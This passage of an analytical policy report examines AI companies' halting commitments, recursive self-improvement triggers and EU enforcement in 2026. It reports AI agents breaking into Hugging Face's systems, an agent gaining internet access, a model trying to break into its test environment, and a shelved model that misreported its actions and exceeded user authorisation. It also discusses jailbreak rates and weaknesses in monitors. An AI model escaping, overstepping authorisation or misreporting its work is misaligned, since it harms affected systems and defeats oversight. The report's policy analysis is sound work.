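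This was a partial halt, and whether it kept the promise depends on what "specified" means. The company described stricter controls on the day it announced that Astra might be Critical. On a generous reading, that description already met the condition for ending a halt, so none was required. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had defined a Critical standard. The company could also argue that the duty to halt began only on 1 September, when it formally declared that Astra had reached Critical. But the same framework requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, so OpenAI was not meant to wait for certainty before acting.

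The main problem with the wording is that it is consistent with the generous reading. A halt that ends once the company has described its safeguards could last only a few hours.

There is a reasonable case for a partial halt, because engineers can't find out whether safeguards hold against a model without running it. OpenAI said it was using smaller training runs to check both the model's behaviour and its protections. But running the model is also the dangerous part. Outsiders would want to know which runs continued and why those were safe enough, and the announcements describe them only in general terms.

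### The evidence and the release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains why the company decided that Astra had reached the level. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found two flaws nobody had known about. Specialists then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and produced working attacks.

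These results bear on the definition, though nobody outside the company can say how many systems count as "many". OpenAI deserves some credit for not arguing over that word for months, as a company that wanted to avoid the label could have done.

OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In its tests of jailbreaks aimed at getting forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once with a probability of:

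1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

The calculation shows that refusals alone could not have justified the release, even though real attempts are not independent. An attacker would also have to get past the separate classifiers that screen conversations and the monitoring of suspicious accounts.

The company also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but by the arithmetic used earlier for aviation, no attempts in 300 tests would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1%. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure we can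 learn much from such results about behavior outside the test settings.

On 3 September OpenAI released a model that its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity work, including writing sample attacks that prove a flaw is real. At first only a small group of testers could use those functions, and defenders were to get wider access later. The red line had therefore become a limit on who could use certain functions of a generally available model.

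### Who decided, and what outsiders could check

Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, which reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The group can't block a decision by delaying its advice, because leadership may act without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The announcements about Astra do not identify which of these people made the judgement.

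Outsiders could check part of the decision. Users can see what the public version refuses, and the makers of the software can confirm the two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its technical report on the model, includes alignment evaluations by the British government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. But the announcements gave outsiders no way to confirm which training runs had stopped, when they restarted, or whether the new controls worked as described. Only employees knew, unlike in the case of He Jiankui, whose colleagues in gene editing knew what he was doing.

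### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a model's capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports, and separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

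The company argued that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace of development. This argument has some merit. If a cautious company stops for a year and nobody else does, the most capable model may belong to a developer that spent less on safeguards, and the cautious company will have less money and influence to change that.

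The problem with this argument is that every company can think of itself as the careful one, and if they all accept it, none of them is bound. A promise to stop matters most when a company has a lot to lose by stopping. That happens when competitors are close, which is also when the new exception would apply. Nicolas Miailhe, who wrote the Korea Times article and organises diplomatic meetings on AI safety, makes a broader version of this complaint, that companies with thresholds "move the goalposts as the race intensifies for fear of losing their edge".

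OpenAI's framework has had a related but narrower exception since 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's. An outsider could check at least two of these conditions, the rival's release and the announcement. Outsiders would find it much harder to check whether a lead is "significant", because companies keep their best models to themselves for months.

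The difference between the two policies was a poor predictor of what the companies did in the summer of 2026. Both companies, including the one that had withdrawn its promise, paused some of their training, mostly because of a series of incidents.

### Incidents and pauses

After OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the work the companies stopped was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Models often use software tools at this stage, so they may be able to affect other systems.

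| What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI restored it job by job over several weeks | The July incident |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Mainly the July incident |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The July incident and early evidence about Astra |
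| Astra work that fell short of the new security controls | Varied by job | The finding that Astra might be Critical |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Incidents involving its own models |
| OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent in training gained limited internet access on 20 September |
| OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Poor results in alignment tests |

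The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's account. In every case, the company itself decided what to stop and when to resume.

Only one row in the table follows purely from a capability threshold. The framework made the Critical level the point at which to halt, but the July incident did more to stop training. An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, and this one embarrassed the company publicly. But an incident can prompt a halt only after something has gone wrong. In this case, the agents had already reached another company's systems, and a more capable model might have done damage that two weeks of engineering could not repair.

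OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over another kind of trigger, the model's behaviour in testing. The model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the previous model its most aligned to date, so progress on alignment evidently doesn't always carry over from one version to the next.

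OpenAI gave up a product it had planned for October when it shelved Astra 6.1, which makes the decision better evidence of restraint than a pause that delays nothing. But OpenAI did not halt development. It hoped to train new models from the same base, according to the AI commentator Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

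### How fast a company can stop

These incidents also provide some figures for how long a halt takes, which matters a great deal in setting a safety margin. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Up to an hour may therefore pass between detection and the pause. By November, OpenAI had a central control that stops research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家.

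Although an hour is very short for an institution, a model acting at machine speed could do a lot in that time. The arrangement at least rightly defaults to a pause when there is doubt. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, a large expense that a less careful competitor could avoid.

Since September OpenAI has also begun to move its checks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It admits that full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, are still an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release.

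This is a better trigger than the Critical level because the company always knows when a run is about to continue, and nobody has to agree on what the model can do. Its weakness is in who has to review the document. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, so even internal review appears to be optional in some cases.

### Embedded evaluators

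Independent evaluation is the obvious remedy, and the companies have offered it. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place outside evaluators inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

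An earlier investigation had shown why access matters. After the July incident, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, and a researcher from another safety group examined what had happened at OpenAI. They had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". In October METR described what it would ideally want for such work, including access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

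On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

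The terms under negotiation were less generous than the pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies reasonably feared that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals, but the same information can be essential for judging how dangerous a model is. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. It had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but the terms were still under discussion in October.

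OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make their colleagues more reluctant to talk to evaluators, and conversations with staff are one of the main things evaluators' access is supposed to provide.

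On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The terms in the table come from Mother Jones and from Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether monitoring would catch them | Six people for four months and two public reports; OpenAI picks the staff they can interview and can request redactions |
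| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

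Some of these terms are less restrictive than they look. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how redactions limit its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction on Transluce is more serious, because the public has no other way to examine internal models.

Together, the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors are on short pilots, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. All three dismissed researchers see the terms as a retreat from his pledge. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet standardised this kind of assessment and that this is only a first phase. It links the work to the White House accord. That accord is worded more loosely, and OpenAI probably satisfies it, as Zvi concedes. He is glad the assessments are happening at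 all, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them.

Better access would not solve every problem with evaluations. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that they are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. There is also no settled way to pay evaluators except through the companies they examine. An evaluator that depends on two or three clients has a reason not to upset them, even if its contract guarantees its independence. According to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That could make terms more uniform, although the companies under examination would found the body themselves.

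By late November 2026, OpenAI had agreements for a first round of embedded assessments, but the reports were still to come. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Outsiders would still have to rely on the company's account of how much of Astra's development stopped in August.

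## Recursive self-improvement as a proposed stopping point

OpenAI judged Astra Critical because of its skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework also covers the automation of AI research, which many campaigners consider the most important place to stop. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, with little or no human work, each new model can help build the next one sooner. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could carry models past every other limit before anyone responded, and a safety margin based on today's pace would then be too small.

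Much of the fear is that AI could vastly increase the supply of researchers. Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, a nonprofit, estimates in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that fewer than a hundred top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose models matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. More than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar argument in a 2026 paper. They warned that governments might lose their chance to act once such an "intelligence explosion" began, according to the Russian news site MK.ru.

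Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French AI safety centre CeSIA, wants a red line on self-improvement because it is a precursor to more dangerous systems. Biologists proposed stopping at a mirror genome for a similar reason. But AI companies already use AI in their research every day, whereas hardly anyone needs a mirror genome.

### Four possible triggers

According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set its line at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that in 2025 the company also had a trigger for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

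Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is High in this area if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, measured against how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a pace of progress, sustained for several months, at which a generation of improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3) takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

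OpenAI's promise to halt applies at the Critical level, while Anthropic's line calls for security and monitoring but no halt.

| Trigger | What an evaluator would measure | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads a set share of a company's research | The proportion of research tasks that AI directs | 26% at Anthropic in August |
| AI doubles the pace of progress for a sustained period | The growth of test scores, and how much of it AI caused | About double at Anthropic by October, mostly because of AI |
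| A generation of improvement takes a fifth of its former time | The time between models a fixed distance apart in ability | Anthropic's pace would cut the time to about half |
| A system builds its successor unaided | Whether people still did any essential part of the work | Not reached at Anthropic, where people still direct the research |

### A quarter of the research and twice the pace

The 26% comes from Anthropic's own index, which stood below 1% in February. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists the figure among the company's actions that critics find hard to reconcile with its calls for caution. Yet in its August risk report, Anthropic denied that its models had reached the threshold of two years' progress in one year.

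The two claims are compatible. Suppose that the 26% of tasks led by AI used to take 26% of the time, that AI now does them instantly, and that nothing else has changed. Then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over half the work. But the index leaves out the help that AI gives to people who are still in charge. If that help let them do the remaining 74% one and a half times as fast, the pace would double after all:

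speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.74 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 2.0

The share of research led by AI therefore says little about speed unless one also knows how much faster everybody else is working.

The amount of code is a similarly poor guide. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, but still calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Even if researchers' output doubles, they may have to wait for computing time to run experiments, so the company as a whole may speed up by less.

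METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

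Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic's threshold "has already been crossed". That is a reasonable reading, but Anthropic could dispute it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.8 times its old level. METR's uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2, so a regulator and a company could argue for months about whether the threshold had been crossed.

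Part of the disagreement with the August report is due to timing. Anthropic trained three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and at least one was unfinished when the report appeared. These models are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic gave in the technical document for Haiku 5.5. A trigger based only on released models would have given a lower reading. Timing does not explain all of the disagreement, since METR also reviewed the August report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration already under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

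### Companies measuring themselves

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude was leading, and also relied on its staff's impressions, which vary enormously. In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and individual productivity gains differ from the company's overall gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised the same doubt about an earlier model. Its author thought that well-informed employees would say the model really sped up their work by a factor closer to 1.5 than to 4.

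In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the size and wording of the staff survey behind that conclusion. It also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could automate all of it.

The November investigation was a big improvement, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a weaker one to keep them from a regulator that can protect secrets. No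 regulator had asked METR for the study, however. McCandlish promised a further report on where the company stands against its own policy.

### What AI researchers think of a red line

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025, before most of this acceleration. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. This probably overstates concern in the field, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and the interviewers found ten of those 25 through referrals and personal contacts.

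Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas, such as teaching AI to tell a good research question from a mediocre one. Company staff said their employers encouraged them to discuss these scenarios, while one academic said that raising them could make a person look like a crackpot. Company researchers see progress before it is public, but they also work for firms that need to impress investors, and either could explain the disagreement. METR's findings support the company researchers' view on speed, but don't settle whether AI can come up with the important ideas.

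The participants were split over red lines, which a former company researcher called "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters saw three difficulties. It is hard to specify a threshold that is precise and also tracks the danger. They also doubted that anyone could verify and enforce the rule without very intrusive surveillance. Finally, they worried that a limit imposed too early would block useful work, while one imposed too late would achieve nothing.

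Five participants clearly preferred transparency, including compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research. One company researcher expected AI to pass any near-term threshold without much happening, in which case a ban would have given up progress for no benefit. Reports would give governments better information before they chose a limit. But reports alone would not stop the research, and they would have to cover models that companies never release. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves and four expected a public release.

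### The demands of July and September

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

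The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown or propose a threshold. They wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all cooperated. In September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to coordinate.

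Civil-society groups went further. On 24 September, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society called for a common threshold for recursive self-improvement, with independent verification. Speakers at AI Safety Connect's conference alongside the UN General Assembly also demanded inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to El Cronista's *UN*. Four days after the joint statement, the Future of Life Institute (2026) called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately.

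Under the present arrangement, two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite conclusions, because one tests for a doubling of progress and the other for a fivefold speed-up. A common threshold would fix this, and verification would replace the companies' own ratings. Governments would still need to set the threshold and decide what happens when a model crosses it, and the companies would resist a low threshold because it would affect work they already do.

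### The case against

One objection is that a literal ban on AI improving AI would stop much routine work. Engineers have always used ordinary tools to improve AI, such as software that optimises code, and models already write programs, grade answers and produce training data. A company could avoid a narrower ban on fully autonomous research by having a manager approve every proposal. The Beijing scientists' rule requires human approval and assistance, but a manager who approved a hundred proposals a day with little scrutiny might satisfy it without slowing the research.

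Drafters could avoid some of this by restricting particular actions, such as AI agents starting training runs above a certain size or changing the system that monitors them. An inspector could check compliance in a company's logs. These rules would not limit how much AI speeds up human researchers, which accounts for most of the acceleration so far.

Monitoring would be intrusive. METR needed test scores for unreleased models, data on computing, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews, and Anthropic still withheld some information it considered too sensitive. Compulsory monitoring would give officials access to valuable secrets, and a leak could speed up competitors. Some interviewed researchers feared that enforcement would need authoritarian control. That fear seems exaggerated while only a few companies with enormous data centres can do this research, but it would become more plausible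 if small groups could do it on ordinary computers.

The monitoring might also fail. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for watching its internal agents and found new weaknesses. As agents lead more of the research, managers depend more on such a system to know what is happening.

Economists also question whether the feedback can sustain itself, since new ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances. Suppose, for illustration, that a model twice as good gives a company twice as much research labour. Because the extra researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips, discoveries might come only 1.6 times as fast. If the next doubling of quality requires twice as many discoveries as the last one, it will take 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25 times as long, and the acceleration will fade. If it requires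 only 1.4 times as many, it will take 1.4 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 0.88 times as long, and each doubling will take less time than the one before.

Nobody has established which case applies. METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no major bottleneck in the coming 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times and it was not confident in the result. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR could also have overstated the acceleration, because tests that a computer can grade leave out messier work. For now the process still depends on people. McCandlish noted that METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The economists' doubt is a good reason not to announce that an intelligence explosion has begun, but it gives governments little reason to wait for one before choosing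 a trigger.

### Which trigger would fire in time

A doubling of pace has already been tested as a trigger. Anthropic's test scores began to rise faster around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. In those months the company made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate. Some delay is unavoidable, because evaluators need results from several models to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good release. Outside evaluators could shorten the delay by testing every quarter and including unreleased models.

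People were still directing the research even at the time of this late reading. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. If Todd is right, a halt triggered in November 2026 would have had about a year to take effect. His extrapolation rests on so few readings that it could easily be wrong in either direction.

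OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would probably come too late to serve as a stopping point. If "several months" means three, the company would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm that the trigger had been met. OpenAI itself calls the speed-up a lagging indicator.

A system that builds its successor unaided would be easier to recognise, but only after the successor exists. A smaller version of the test could give earlier warning. One of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues suggested watching for an AI that trains a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, entirely by itself. Evaluators could repeat this test on every new model without learning the company's secret methods. They would have to decide how often a model must succeed to pass, and an AI that can train a small model might not be able to train a frontier one.

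The share of research led by AI gives the earliest warning of the four. Anthropic would have crossed a 10% threshold between February and August 2026. By Todd's extrapolation, a 50% threshold would leave only about six months before near-full automation. The share is also the easiest of the four to manipulate, because a company can split simple jobs into many tasks or list a person as the leader. Outside evaluators would need to draw their own sample of tasks and judge who led each one. They would also need to start soon, because any threshold of 25% or less would now require Anthropic to stop doing something it already does.

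## Red lines in law: the European Union and the American states

OpenAI could decide for itself what its promise to halt meant, and Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause, but neither company can decide what a statute means or withdraw it. Legislatures, however, have mostly used statutes to forbid particular uses of AI. For the most capable models, the laws now in force largely let each company choose its own limit and require it to write that limit down.

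### Two kinds of limit in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using AI that manipulates people in ways that cause significant harm, exploits vulnerable people, or scores people on their social behaviour so that others treat them unfairly. It also forbids scraping photographs from the internet to build facial-recognition databases, and using people's faces or other bodily data to infer their political opinions. A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

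*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classes 90% of the EU's prohibitions as conditional. Police may not normally use live facial recognition in public places, for example, but the Act lets them do so to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack. Conditional bans are not red lines in the strict sense, because the drafters listed the benefits that justify an exception.

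A newer prohibition comes closer to limiting what a system can do. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit content about people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban followed a scandal that had prompted the Commission to open an investigation in January into the social network X over such images and its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

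The EU AI Act does not ban any general-purpose model, however capable. If a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, its developer takes on extra duties, but the Act does not require a halt. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

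The maximum fine for neglecting these duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover. In both sets of rules, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €3.5 billion for running a banned social-scoring system, but at most €1.5 billion for failing to assess whether its model helps people make biological weapons. If penalties should reflect possible harm, the second fine should be the larger. The difference makes more sense as a judgement about proof, since a court can more easily establish that a company scored people than decide whether a risk assessment was good enough.

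### A limit that each company sets

The code of practice explains how a developer can meet its duties on systemic risk. A company that signs the code defines a series of tiers for each such risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The tiers are based mainly on what a model can do. They must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The company then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin.

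A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict or withdraw it, or add safeguards and assess the risks again. But the company defines the risk tiers and judges its own results, much as it does under its own safety framework.

The code also has less legal force than its detail suggests. A company may use it to demonstrate compliance, but Schwab and colleagues point out that only an official harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and nobody has yet written one for general-purpose models. Lawmakers have since removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry, reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect". The code therefore binds only its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic.

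The Commission can still argue that a company's tiers are too lax, because the Act itself requires developers to reduce systemic risks. In practice, the limit will depend on which companies the Commission challenges and whether the courts agree.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The table shows how it can escalate a case.

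| Step | What the Commission can do | What it had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Ask for documents and answers by a deadline, with fines for misleading replies | Questioned about ten leading developers, then OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents |
| Evaluation | Test the model itself or appoint experts to do so | None announced |
| Order | Require the company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
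| Fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

The first requests went out in late August. They covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said they had gone to about ten companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A separate set of requests dealt with copyright.

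The Commission then turned to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. On 11 September a spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

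The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. It received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission had still "only sent requests for information".

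The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and these incidents happened during tests. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading the trigger is the escape, which leaves no safety margin. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks from development too. If the courts accepted the argument, the Commission could act before a model escaped, which would matter far more than any fine in these two cases.

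By early December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking questions. A dangerous capability that doubled every four months, as in the earlier illustration of a safety margin, would have more than doubled in that time. There are good reasons for some of the delay, since the Commission had no enforcement powers when the attack happened, and an order that a court later overturned could weaken every order after it.

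The AI Office may also be understaffed. A report by Pour Demain, a policy group, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain and other groups have since asked EU leaders to let the Commission use all its powers, including fines and removing models from the market. They also want the Commission to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

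Even the strongest order, to withdraw a model, only takes it off the European market, and the company could go on training it in California. Scholars disagree about how much European rules change what companies do elsewhere. One argument reviewed by Schwab and colleagues is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra documents only in Europe. Others answer that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that building a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument seems stronger for safeguards trained into a model than for a duty to stop, since a company can obey a European withdrawal order without changing what it does elsewhere.

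### California, New York and Illinois

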